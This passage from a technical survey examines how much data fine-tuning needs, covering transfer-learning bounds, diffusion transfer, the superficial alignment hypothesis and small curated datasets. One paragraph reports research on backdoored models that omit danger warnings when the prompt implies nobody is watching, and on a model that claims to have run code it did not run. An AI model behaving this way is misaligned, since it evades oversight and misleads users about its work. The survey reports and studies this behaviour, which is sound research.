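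For a network with billions of weights, $V$ is enormous, and by the formula it would be better to keep the source data alongside any curated set of a few thousand items. Training only a small adapter reduces the number of adjustable weights, but the theorem doesn't cover a class of models obtained by training on the source data.

### An exchange rate between source and target examples

The bound is often too pessimistic about source data alone. Because it adds the domain distance to the error, it suggests that the target error has a fixed floor however large the source sample is. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example in which inputs are points on a line and the correct label changes at 0.5. Source points are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target points from 0 to 1. Domain distances of this kind come to 0.25, which suggests an error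 floor of 25%. But half of the source points fall between 0 and 1, where they are as useful as target points, so a large enough source sample locates the boundary to any desired precision.

Their alternative measure, the transfer exponent, compares excess errors. The excess error of a classifier is its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. The source has transfer exponent $\rho$ if, for some constant $C$, every classifier in the class satisfies

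$$(\text{excess target error})^{\rho} \le C \cdot (\text{excess source error})$$

The smallest such $\rho$ is the most informative. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, a classifier within 0.1% of the best on the source is also within 0.1% of the best on the target. At $\rho = 3$, it might be 10% worse than the best on the target. If the labels are equally noisy in both domains, $n$ source examples are worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ target examples, ignoring constants.

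| Transfer exponent | Worth of a million source examples | Worth of a billion | Worth of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Another of their examples shows where the exponent comes from. The boundary is at 0, and the difficulty lies just to its right. Target points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so among 1,000 of them the nearest is about 0.001 from the boundary. Source points thin out near the boundary, with a share of $t^3$ within distance $t$, so it takes a billion of them to get one about that close. Most source points lie far from the boundary and help little in locating it.

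The exponent depends on the direction of transfer. In this example, it is 1 when transferring from the evenly spread distribution to the thinned-out one. The exponent can also fall below 1, which makes each source example worth more than a target example. This can happen when the source has more points near the boundary than the target does, or when its labels are cleaner, as they may be for laboratory data compared with field data.

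A curated set of 1,000 examples therefore doubles the effective sample when added to a billion source examples at $\rho = 3$, but increases it by only one part in a million at $\rho = 1$. The transfer exponent can be finite only if the best classifier for the source is also a best one for the target. When it isn't, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a guarantee under which source data can lower the target error only to that of the best source classifier, and any further reduction requires target data. Fine-tuning to replace the base model's usual answers is an example of this case, since a perfect copy of the pretraining distribution would still give the old answers. A small curated set then supplies information that no amount of source data contains.

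### What no method can guarantee

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove a matching lower bound. For any learning method and any $\rho \ge 1$, there is a source and a target with that exponent for which, with probability at least 2%, the method's error is no lower than a constant multiple of the rate for $n_S^{1/\rho} + n_T$ target examples. Since that sum is at most twice its larger part, combining the samples cannot guarantee a much lower error than using the better one alone. Identifying the better sample would require knowing $\rho$, but their method achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing it. The method keeps every classifier that performs nearly as well as the best one on the target sample, then picks the one with the lowest error on the source sample.

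This lower bound is for the worst pair of distributions at each exponent, and the error for a particular pair can be lower. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, studied the prediction of a number from an input between 0 and 1, with target inputs spread evenly and source inputs scarce near 0. They found that the two samples together can beat either alone by more than a constant factor, because target examples cover the region near 0 while the more numerous source examples cover the rest. For a smooth function of the simplest kind they treat and a source density proportional to $x^3$, ignoring constants, 100 million source examples alone give a squared error of about 10⁻⁴, as do a million target examples alone. Together they give about 2×10⁻⁵. The gain begins only when the target sample exceeds roughly the square root of the source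 sample, here 10,000, so a curated set of 1,000 would be too small to produce it.

Pooling source and target examples can give worse results than training on the target examples alone. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a source and a target that share the same best classifier, yet training on the pooled examples leaves an expected excess target error of at least 25%, while training on the target sample alone succeeds. With the noisiest labels, 8 million source examples are enough to cause this failure when there are 1,000 target examples. A rough explanation is that chance imbalances among 8 million noisy labels run to more than a thousand, which can outweigh the whole target sample. When labels are nearly clean, pooling is close to optimal. The result favours giving curated data extra weight or its own stage of training, as fine-tuning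 does, over mixing it into the pretraining data at its natural proportion.

The same paper considers source data drawn from a very large number of distributions, with only a few noisy examples from each, which is a little like text collected from many websites. Even if every source has the same best classifier as the target, no method can guarantee a better rate than the target sample gives alone. A method can guarantee a better rate if it is given a ranking of the sources by closeness to the target. The ranking can't be learned from the examples, so someone has to supply it from knowledge of where the data came from.

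### From classifiers to generators

A language model can be treated as a classifier whose label is the next token, but two models with equal accuracy can have different output distributions, as the digit-sorting example showed. A model that gives a word 51% probability and its only alternative 49% makes the same classification as one that gives them 99% and 1%, but the KL divergence of the first from the second is 1.57 nats at that token. Bounds on classification error therefore constrain a generator's output distribution only weakly.

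Hanneke and Kpotufe describe source points on one sphere and target points on a larger sphere around the same centre, with a flat boundary through that centre. The two sets of inputs don't overlap, so density ratios and KL divergence are infinite or undefined. Yet the transfer exponent is 1, because the same plane separates the labels on both spheres, and source data is therefore as good as target data for training a classifier. A generator that has learned only the small sphere would still never produce a point on the large one. It would also have to learn the new radius, which the theorem doesn't account for.

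The theorems also assume that the learner has both samples, whereas a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model usually has a trained network and no pretraining data. The result closest to this situation is a version of Hanneke and Kpotufe's method that processes the source first. It finds all classifiers that do nearly as well as the best on the source, discards the source data, and then uses the target sample to choose among those classifiers. A pretrained network is only one member of such a set. Its weights don't specify the other members, and ordinary fine-tuning can move outside the set. Nor can anyone determine $\rho$ from a trained network alone, because the definition of $\rho$ covers every classifier in the class.

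The exchange rate is best used to explain how two large samples can differ so much in value. It cannot be used to predict how many curated examples a given language model needs.

### Theorems for diffusion models

Diffusion models have results of their own, which concern the generated distribution directly. A diffusion model learns the score at each noise level, meaning the direction in which a noisy item should move to become more probable. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Diffusion Models*, proved that the target's score is the source's score plus a correction:

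$$\nabla \log q_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x_0 \mid x_t)}\!\left[\frac{q(x_0)}{p(x_0)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the source, $q$ the target, $x_0$ a clean item and $x_t$ its noisy version. For each noisy item, the correction averages the density ratio over the clean source items that could have produced it, then points in the direction that increases this average. The pretrained network stays unchanged. A domain classifier estimates the density ratio, and a second small network learns the average.

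The theorem assumes that both domains use the same noising process and that the density ratio exists, so the source must give some probability to everything in the target. It is exact only if the score and the ratio are both perfect, and the researchers don't prove how many target examples the classifier needs. They argue that telling two domains apart should take fewer examples than learning to generate one of them, which is plausible but unproven. Their method also needs source samples to train the second network. If the target is far from the source, few of those samples have a high density ratio, so training has the same sampling problem as importance weighting. The researchers add two training terms that use the target examples, which may reduce this problem.

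Ouyang and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane, with two clusters in the source and two in the target, using 10,000 source points and 10, 100 or 1,000 target points. They scored each method by the average target density at the points it generated, treating a higher score as better. With 1,000 target points, guidance scored 0.673 and fine-tuning 0.335. But real target points would average only about 0.40, calculated from the cluster positions and widths. The score of 0.673 means the generated points crowd around the cluster centres, so guidance narrowed the distribution. Fine-tuning came closer to 0.40 with 1,000 target points, while guidance came closer with 10, scoring 0.417 against 0.290.

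The second test used recordings of heart activity, with 21,837 in the source collection and a tenth of a 6,877-recording collection as the target sample. Guidance reached an FID of 10.46, compared with 11.01 for a model trained only on the target sample. With guidance, 53% of the real recordings had at least one generated recording close to them, compared with 37% for the target-only model. This improvement in coverage is better evidence than the density scores, because a narrowed distribution would tend to lower coverage.

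Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning*, do prove rates. They study models that generate an item $x$ from a condition $y$, such as an image from a text prompt. Their main assumption is that every task, source or target, depends on the condition only through the same short summary of it. Pretraining on $K$ source tasks with $n$ examples each learns an encoder that computes this summary. The developer then freezes the encoder and trains the rest of the network on $m$ target examples. If $F$ measures the complexity of the rest of the network and $H$ that of the encoder, the estimation errors in the score are roughly

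$$\text{transfer: } \frac{F}{m} + \frac{KF + H}{nK} \qquad\qquad \text{from scratch: } \frac{F + H}{m}$$

Fewer target examples are enough because they no longer have to train the encoder. They still have to train the rest of the network from scratch, because the theorem does not account for its pretrained weights. Fine-tuning normally starts from those weights, so the theorem may overestimate how many target examples fine-tuning needs.

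The proof also requires smooth scores, data with few extreme values, and source tasks diverse enough that any encoder that works well for them also works for the target. Cheng and colleagues say this diversity is hard to verify in practice. They offer an alternative that assumes all tasks are drawn at random from one population, but then the encoder's share of the error shrinks only with the number of source tasks, however many examples each contains.

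The guarantee is much weaker for the generated distribution itself. The part of the bound that depends on the number of target examples, $m$, falls as $m^{-1/(d_x+d_y+9)}$, where $d_x$ is the dimension of the items and $d_y$ that of the summary. In the researchers' experiment, $d_x$ was 50 and $d_y$ was 10, so halving this part would take $2^{69}$ (about 6×10²⁰) times as many target examples. When training from scratch, with the full 100-dimensional condition in place of the summary, the same halving would take $2^{159}$ times as many.

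The experimental results were far better than that. The model was pretrained on ten related tasks with 1,000 examples each, then used to reconstruct a random path from 100 noisy measurements. The table shows the mean squared error in the estimated average path.

| Target examples | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | 14.47 | 3.68 | 2.45 | 1.90 | 0.91 |
| From scratch | 21.99 | 10.61 | 5.71 | 1.77 | 1.04 |

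Increasing the number of target examples from 10 to 100 cut the pretrained model's error about sixteenfold, while the corresponding part of the bound falls by 3%. The error and the bound measure different things, but a gap this large means the bound can't be used to predict the error. The advantage of pretraining was greatest at 20 and 30 examples and had nearly disappeared by 50, which fits the theory that pretraining matters most when target data are scarce.

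Stronger assumptions give a much better rate. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Yang and others in which the target-sample part of the bound falls as $m^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many target examples, whatever the dimension. The result assumes that both domains are linear transformations of hidden variables with the same distribution. Fine-tuning then has to learn only the target's transformation, because the rest can be learned from the source. Cheng and colleagues consider this assumption stringent.

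## Measurements of how much information adaptation needs

Several groups have measured adaptation directly rather than deriving bounds on it. They count the examples, trained parameters or bits needed to bring a model to a given score. Much of this work tests the superficial alignment hypothesis, whose original wording was vague enough that both its supporters and its critics could be right.

### A thousand examples

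In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and that alignment (here, turning a base model into a helpful assistant) only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Most examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. The answers kept to one style, though the prompts covered many subjects.

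People then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. This is good evidence that a few examples can change the style of nearly every answer. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because people judging answers to open-ended prompts may reward a clear layout as much as correct content.

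In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on 100 to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions, and measured accuracy on standard benchmarks. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, for instance, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The power law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but accuracy kept improving beyond the first few examples.

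They also trained one Llama-3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7% and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred those of the less accurate LIMA version 84.4% of the time and those of the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

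Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. The correlations they cite in support are less convincing. In mathematics, total mistakes correlated only slightly more strongly with reasoning mistakes ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with formatting mistakes ($r^2$ = 0.93), across just four versions of the model. Even a steady fall in reasoning mistakes doesn't prove that the model learned a new skill. As they acknowledge, it may have learned to apply an old one more reliably.

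### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms "knowledge" and "format" with a length in bits. The complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model:

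$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The model's weights don't count towards the length. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

No procedure can compute this minimum in general, so the researchers built programs in several ways and kept the shortest for each score. Some programs store a prompt with instructions or worked examples and put it before every question. Others store a set of training examples, fine-tune the model on them and then answer the questions. The rest store a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter. A program's length includes its script but excludes Python and its public libraries.

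The programs that contain text store it in compressed form, using the model itself. Arithmetic coding takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a text to which the model gives probability $p$. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. A curated example therefore takes few bits if the model already gives it a high probability. A program that trains on stored examples decompresses each batch with the model as updated so far, so later batches take fewer bits if they resemble earlier ones. At an assumed two bits per token, LIMA's whole dataset would take about 1.5 million bits, or less than 200 kilobytes.

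Very short programs raised scores substantially. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference translations. The scripts alone take up 2,080 to 8,376 bits depending on the method, so ordinary code makes up about half or more of each of these two programs.

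Prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. Olmo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4% on GSM8K, so the last six points took about 275 times as many bits as all the earlier gains. This accounts for both earlier findings, that a little information brings most of the improvement and that performance still rises with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a length that counts as "superficial", so superficiality is a matter of degree in their version of the hypothesis.

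The mathematics score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, levelled off only when the program reached about 5×10¹⁰ bits, or 6 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program stores a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. But the training data compresses to about 3×10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training run exactly would reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length. The 5×10¹⁰ bits are therefore a very loose upper bound, and no measured length rules out a shorter program.

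The best program for a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B reached only 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas the developers' post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. However, the post-training data for both Olmo3 and SmolLM3 included training material for GSM8K and for the instruction-following benchmark. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in program length.

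Program length also leaves out the resources used to find the program. The adapters for mathematics were trained on 395,000 examples, so a short program doesn't imply that a small curated set would be enough. It also doesn't imply that the model changed only its style. The rules of a newly invented cipher, which the model could never have seen, might fit into a few hundred bits. The researchers also had no good estimate of how long the programs would be without a model, so they could not measure how much information the model contributes.

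### Training a handful of parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to make the adapter as small as possible. They built fixed matrices from the model's weights and random numbers, and trained only a few multipliers shared across layers. With 13 trained parameters, or 208 bits, reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

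Morris and colleagues suggest that the update has to store more in supervised fine-tuning than in training with a grader that marks answers right or wrong. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word of an answer, including details that don't affect whether it is correct. The grader supplies at most one bit per attempt, all of it about correctness. On this view, a curated set of demonstrations may need a larger update than the behaviour itself requires, because the examples also contain their writers' habits.

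Much of the 15-point gain may be due to answer format. In another experiment, with different training problems and prompts, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised its score only to 91.8%. But the benefit wasn't confined to easy problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters. All the tests were in mathematics.

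*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across more kinds of task. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

### A contrary measurement

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined a change as superficial if it can be made in the model's last layer alone. This layer turns an internal summary of the text so far into scores for the next token. They adjusted only this layer and froze the earlier ones, which combine information from different words. To avoid adding outside knowledge, they trained the layer to reproduce the next-token probabilities of LLaMA2-chat, an aligned version of the same base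 model.

| | Base model | New last layer | Fully aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy, 7B model | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, 13B model | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

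The new layer reproduced all of the safety improvement but, on average, only 58% of the mathematics gain. It reduced KL divergence from the aligned model almost to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but by less in later tokens. In one example, the adjusted model set out its working step by step, as the aligned model does, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but not for reasoning.

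Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adjusting the last layer is a poor way to find a short program. When they fine-tuned only the last layer of Olmo3-7B on task data, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. The original test instead trained the last layer to copy an aligned model. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the last layer has about 131 million weights, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if the last layer can extract it. But the main disagreement is over definitions. A change can take very few bits and still alter how the model combines information in its earlier layers, as the 13-parameter adapters do.

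### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Scores before fine-tuning can't show whether a model lacks a skill or merely fails to use it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by the number of useful bits that the model absorbs in training. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits needed to encode the $i$-th training answer with the model as it stands just before training on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the average number that the finished model needs for a new answer. The excess description length over $n$ examples is

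$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose encoding five answers in turn during training takes 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and the finished model encodes a new answer in 2 bits. The total is 25 bits. The finished model would use 10 bits for five new answers, so it absorbed the other 15, which is the EDL. If the answers are random, the model can memorise them but gets no better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL is zero.

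*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several model families and finds that eliciting an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues also give evidence that already having the skill causes this reduction. When they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation, it later needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. Whether training elicits a skill or teaches one also affects how large an adapter has to be. Adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 absorbed bits per parameter when eliciting, and at about 1 bit or more when teaching.

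### The base model as a mixture of behaviours

A simple Bayesian model shows how so few examples could be enough. Treat the base model as a weighted mixture of behaviours, each with its own output distribution:

$$p_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the prior probability of behaviour $k$. Each curated example multiplies the odds of behaviour $k$ by the ratio of the example's probability under that behaviour to its probability under the rest of the mixture. Equivalently, each example adds the logarithm of this ratio to the log-odds.

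Suppose the wanted behaviour has a prior weight of one in a million, and each example favours it by 0.5 nats on average, meaning the example is about 1.65 times as likely under that behaviour as under the rest. The log-odds start at −13.8 and rise by 0.5 per example, so the behaviour outweighs all the alternatives combined after about 28 examples. The switch is fairly abrupt, with the behaviour's weight rising from about 2% after 20 examples to 55% after 28 and 98% after 36. The table gives the number of examples needed for other values.

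| Prior weight | 0.1 nats per example | 0.5 nats per example | 2 nats per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 70 | 14 | 4 |
| One in a million | 139 | 28 | 7 |
| One in a billion | 208 | 42 | 11 |
| One in a trillion | 277 | 56 | 14 |

The number of examples needed to select a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A developer would need about a million draws to find the one-in-a-million behaviour by sampling, but 28 suitable examples are enough to select it. A single long answer can also be enough, since 200 tokens at 0.1 nats each supply 20 nats, more than the 13.8 required. But if a behaviour's prior weight is exactly zero, no number of examples will raise it.

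Donoway and colleagues consider a learner that starts with $m$ equally likely hypotheses and sees one example that fits only one of them. They suggest that a pretrained model may be in this position when it already has the right skill and only has to identify which of its skills the task calls for. A single yes-or-no answer can then supply many bits. If one of 1,024 hypotheses predicts "yes" and the others predict "no", seeing "yes" supplies 10 bits. But "yes" is very unlikely, so the average over both answers stays below one bit. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly state that this average can exceed the entropy of the answer. The average is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the answer, which cannot exceed the entropy of either.

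Hidden behaviours provide an indirect test of the mixture account. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to behave badly only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One of them would then leave out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. After this training, every model that already had a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did.

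The same method worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes writes as if it had run code when it hasn't, though only on prompts that are hard to find. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought out this behaviour 64% as strongly as training the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model. A higher prior weight for the hidden behaviours would explain these results, though Kane and colleagues don't interpret them in terms of a mixture. Internal features left over from earlier training would also explain them, if those features make a behaviour easier to learn, and this explanation doesn't require a fixed set of behaviours to choose from.

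### Where gradient training departs from Bayes' rule

Training all the parameters largely closed the gap in these experiments, and the models learned the apparently absent behaviours too. Gradient descent can build a missing behaviour because it changes the network that produces every behaviour in the mixture, whereas Bayes' rule can change only the mixture's weights. These results don't cleanly refute the rule about zero weights, because no finite number of samples can show that a weight is exactly zero. New facts are a better test. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended, and its accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 8% to 65%. The training set contained those same questions, but accuracy also rose from 12% to 37% on questions that required combining an event with another fact.

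A Bayesian learner counts each example once, but fine-tuning often passes over a small dataset several times. Zhou and colleagues trained for up to 15 passes and chose versions from between the fifth and the tenth. If each pass counted as fresh evidence, seven passes over four examples would have the same effect as 28 separate examples, although four examples provide much less evidence about which behaviour the developer wants. Donoway and colleagues note that training far past the best stopping point can worsen predictions on new data.

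The order of the examples does not affect the final weights under Bayes' rule, and there is no learning rate to choose. In gradient training, example order and learning rate can both affect the result, and so can the choice of algorithm, as it did in the 13-parameter experiments.

The shape of the learning curve is another discrepancy. A mixture with one rare behaviour should show a long delay and then a fast switch, but Raghavendra and colleagues found gradual gains up to thousands of examples. A mixture could produce gradual gains if a task like mathematics consists of many separate skills, each with its own prior weight and each supported by only some of the examples, because the common skills would appear first and the rare ones much later. A network that builds new skills slowly would produce a similar curve, so accuracy at different dataset sizes can't distinguish the two explanations.

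## Experiments on language models: behaviour against number of examples

Most experiments with small curated sets use a single dataset size, which can show that this many examples were enough but not whether fewer would have been. A few experiments vary the size, for behaviours ranging from tone of voice to arithmetic. Some of these behaviours need fewer than a hundred examples, while others need thousands.

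### Eighty answers on sensitive topics

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison tried to change how OpenAI's GPT-3 models answered sensitive questions. They wrote down the positions they wanted the models to take, such as opposing violence and leaving diagnosis to doctors, then fine-tuned the models on 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and the other ten addressed areas where the models had done badly. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), or one byte for every 4.75 million in GPT-3's training data. The largest model received about 40 weight updates, from two passes through the dataset in batches of four.

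The researchers trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each size, people rated 120 answers to 40 new questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the written positions. Ratings rose at every size, and rose most in the largest models. At 175 billion parameters, the average rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, memorised answers can't explain most of the improvement.

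As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned the same models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia articles, matched in length to the curated answers. These models' automated toxicity scores fell between those of the original models and those of the models trained on the 80 curated answers, so good prose alone probably accounts for some of the change. But the control passages weren't in question-and-answer form. The original GPT-3 often responded to a question with a story or a rant, so some of the higher ratings may only reflect that the models trained on curated answers had learned to answer questions. A control set of neutral, well-written answers would have separated this effect from the effect of what the curated answers said.

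In preliminary tests on the largest model, results mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. These tests measured punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question, so the figure applies to format and may not apply to values. Solaiman and Dennison also suggest that larger models should need fewer examples, but their experiment doesn't test this directly because every model received the same 80 examples.

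Later work supports the finding that small sets can change behaviour. LIMA's 1,000 examples changed the style of nearly every answer, and *DataRx* (2026) reports that a small number of safety examples can offset the decline in safety caused by fine-tuning on a specific task. The effect of model size is less clear. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and found that going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples helped all three about equally. The extra examples cut held-out loss by about 20% on a dataset about leasing and by about 8% on one about security. But the largest of these models was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, compared with 1,400 times in the GPT-3 experiment.

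### A conversational tone from 100 examples

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, varied the number of examples directly. They wanted a voice assistant's answers to sound natural when read aloud. Another language model wrote 10,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then rewrote the answers in a conversational tone. The researchers measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for shorter sentences and shorter words:

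$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

For example, a text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores about 76. Every training answer had to score at least 75, and a model's answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60.

Adapters for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were trained on 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 examples. In most configurations, 100 examples and at most 20 weight updates were enough to make more than 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 held-out questions conversational. Using more than 1,000 examples brought little improvement. Without fine-tuning, the model consistently failed to adopt a conversational tone, even when its instructions asked for one. A version with 8 billion parameters needed about as many examples.

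The answers also became closer in meaning to the reference answers, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. This is some evidence that the answers kept their content, but the reference answers were also in the new style, which may have raised the similarity.

This behaviour is easy to learn from examples because it appears in every sentence, so each answer provides a lot of evidence for it. The minimum number of examples may be well below 100, the smallest set Marquardt and Brule tried. But the score measures only word and sentence length, so a model could meet the target and still sound unnatural.

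### Values from a questionnaire

Both experiments tested models on the kind of task they were trained on. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a questionnaire and looked for changes in their behaviour on other kinds of task. They wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values, such as the importance of honest communication, and varied the question wording to turn them into 16,000 training examples. Each example contains a request to rate from 1 to 6 how much a statement motivates the model's actions, followed by a single-digit answer.

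In each run, the researchers lowered the ratings for one value and kept the model's own ratings for the other 19. For comparison, they trained another copy on the model's own ratings for all 20. Any difference between the two copies should therefore come from the lowered ratings, not the question format.

They then gave the models moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model had labelled each post with its central value and the verdict that high or low commitment to it would imply. In a separate test, the researchers changed several ratings at once to discourage power-seeking and had the models play 134 text adventure games.

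| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the target value's rating on new statements | 2.03 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Average change in other values' ratings | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Shift in moral judgements in the expected direction (percentage points) | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Change in power-seeking in the games | +2% | −20% | 0% |

All three models learned the questionnaire about equally well, but only Qwen's behaviour changed much outside it. The training cut the harm Qwen's choices did to other characters by 47%. Qwen started with much more power-seeking and harm than the other two, which left more room for improvement.

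The content of the statements also seems to matter. The statements about getting along with others mostly concerned politeness, such as saying "please", while the matching Reddit posts were about difficult relationships. Lowering this value moved Qwen's judgements 7.2 points in the wrong direction. For being dependable, the statements and posts both concerned promises and obligations, and judgements moved as expected in all three models. But even relevant statements don't guarantee that judgements will follow. Falcon's rating for personal security fell by 2.23 points on the questionnaire, yet its judgements moved 6.4 points in the wrong direction.

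Each value had only about 30 statements, so a few dozen distinct statements can be enough to change ratings of new ones. Nie and colleagues didn't vary the number, so their results don't show whether more statements would have produced more change in the other settings.

### Specialised text and forgetting

To write like the documents of a particular field, a model has to learn their whole distribution of words. *Minifinetuning* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) adapted small models to medical, legal and mathematical text and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 2,000 texts (4 million tokens) lowered the perplexity of a 1.1-billion-parameter model by 16.9% on legal text, 9.3% on medical text and 3.5% on mathematical text.

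Training on the legal text also raised perplexity on general web text by 0.9%. These percentage changes compound with length, so a typical 200-token legal passage became about 10¹⁶ times as likely, and a general passage of the same length became about one-sixth as likely.

Minifinetuning reduces this forgetting by changing what the model learns to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the actual next word towards 100%. Minifinetuning instead starts from the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, $p$, and moves it only part of the way towards the actual next word, $l$:

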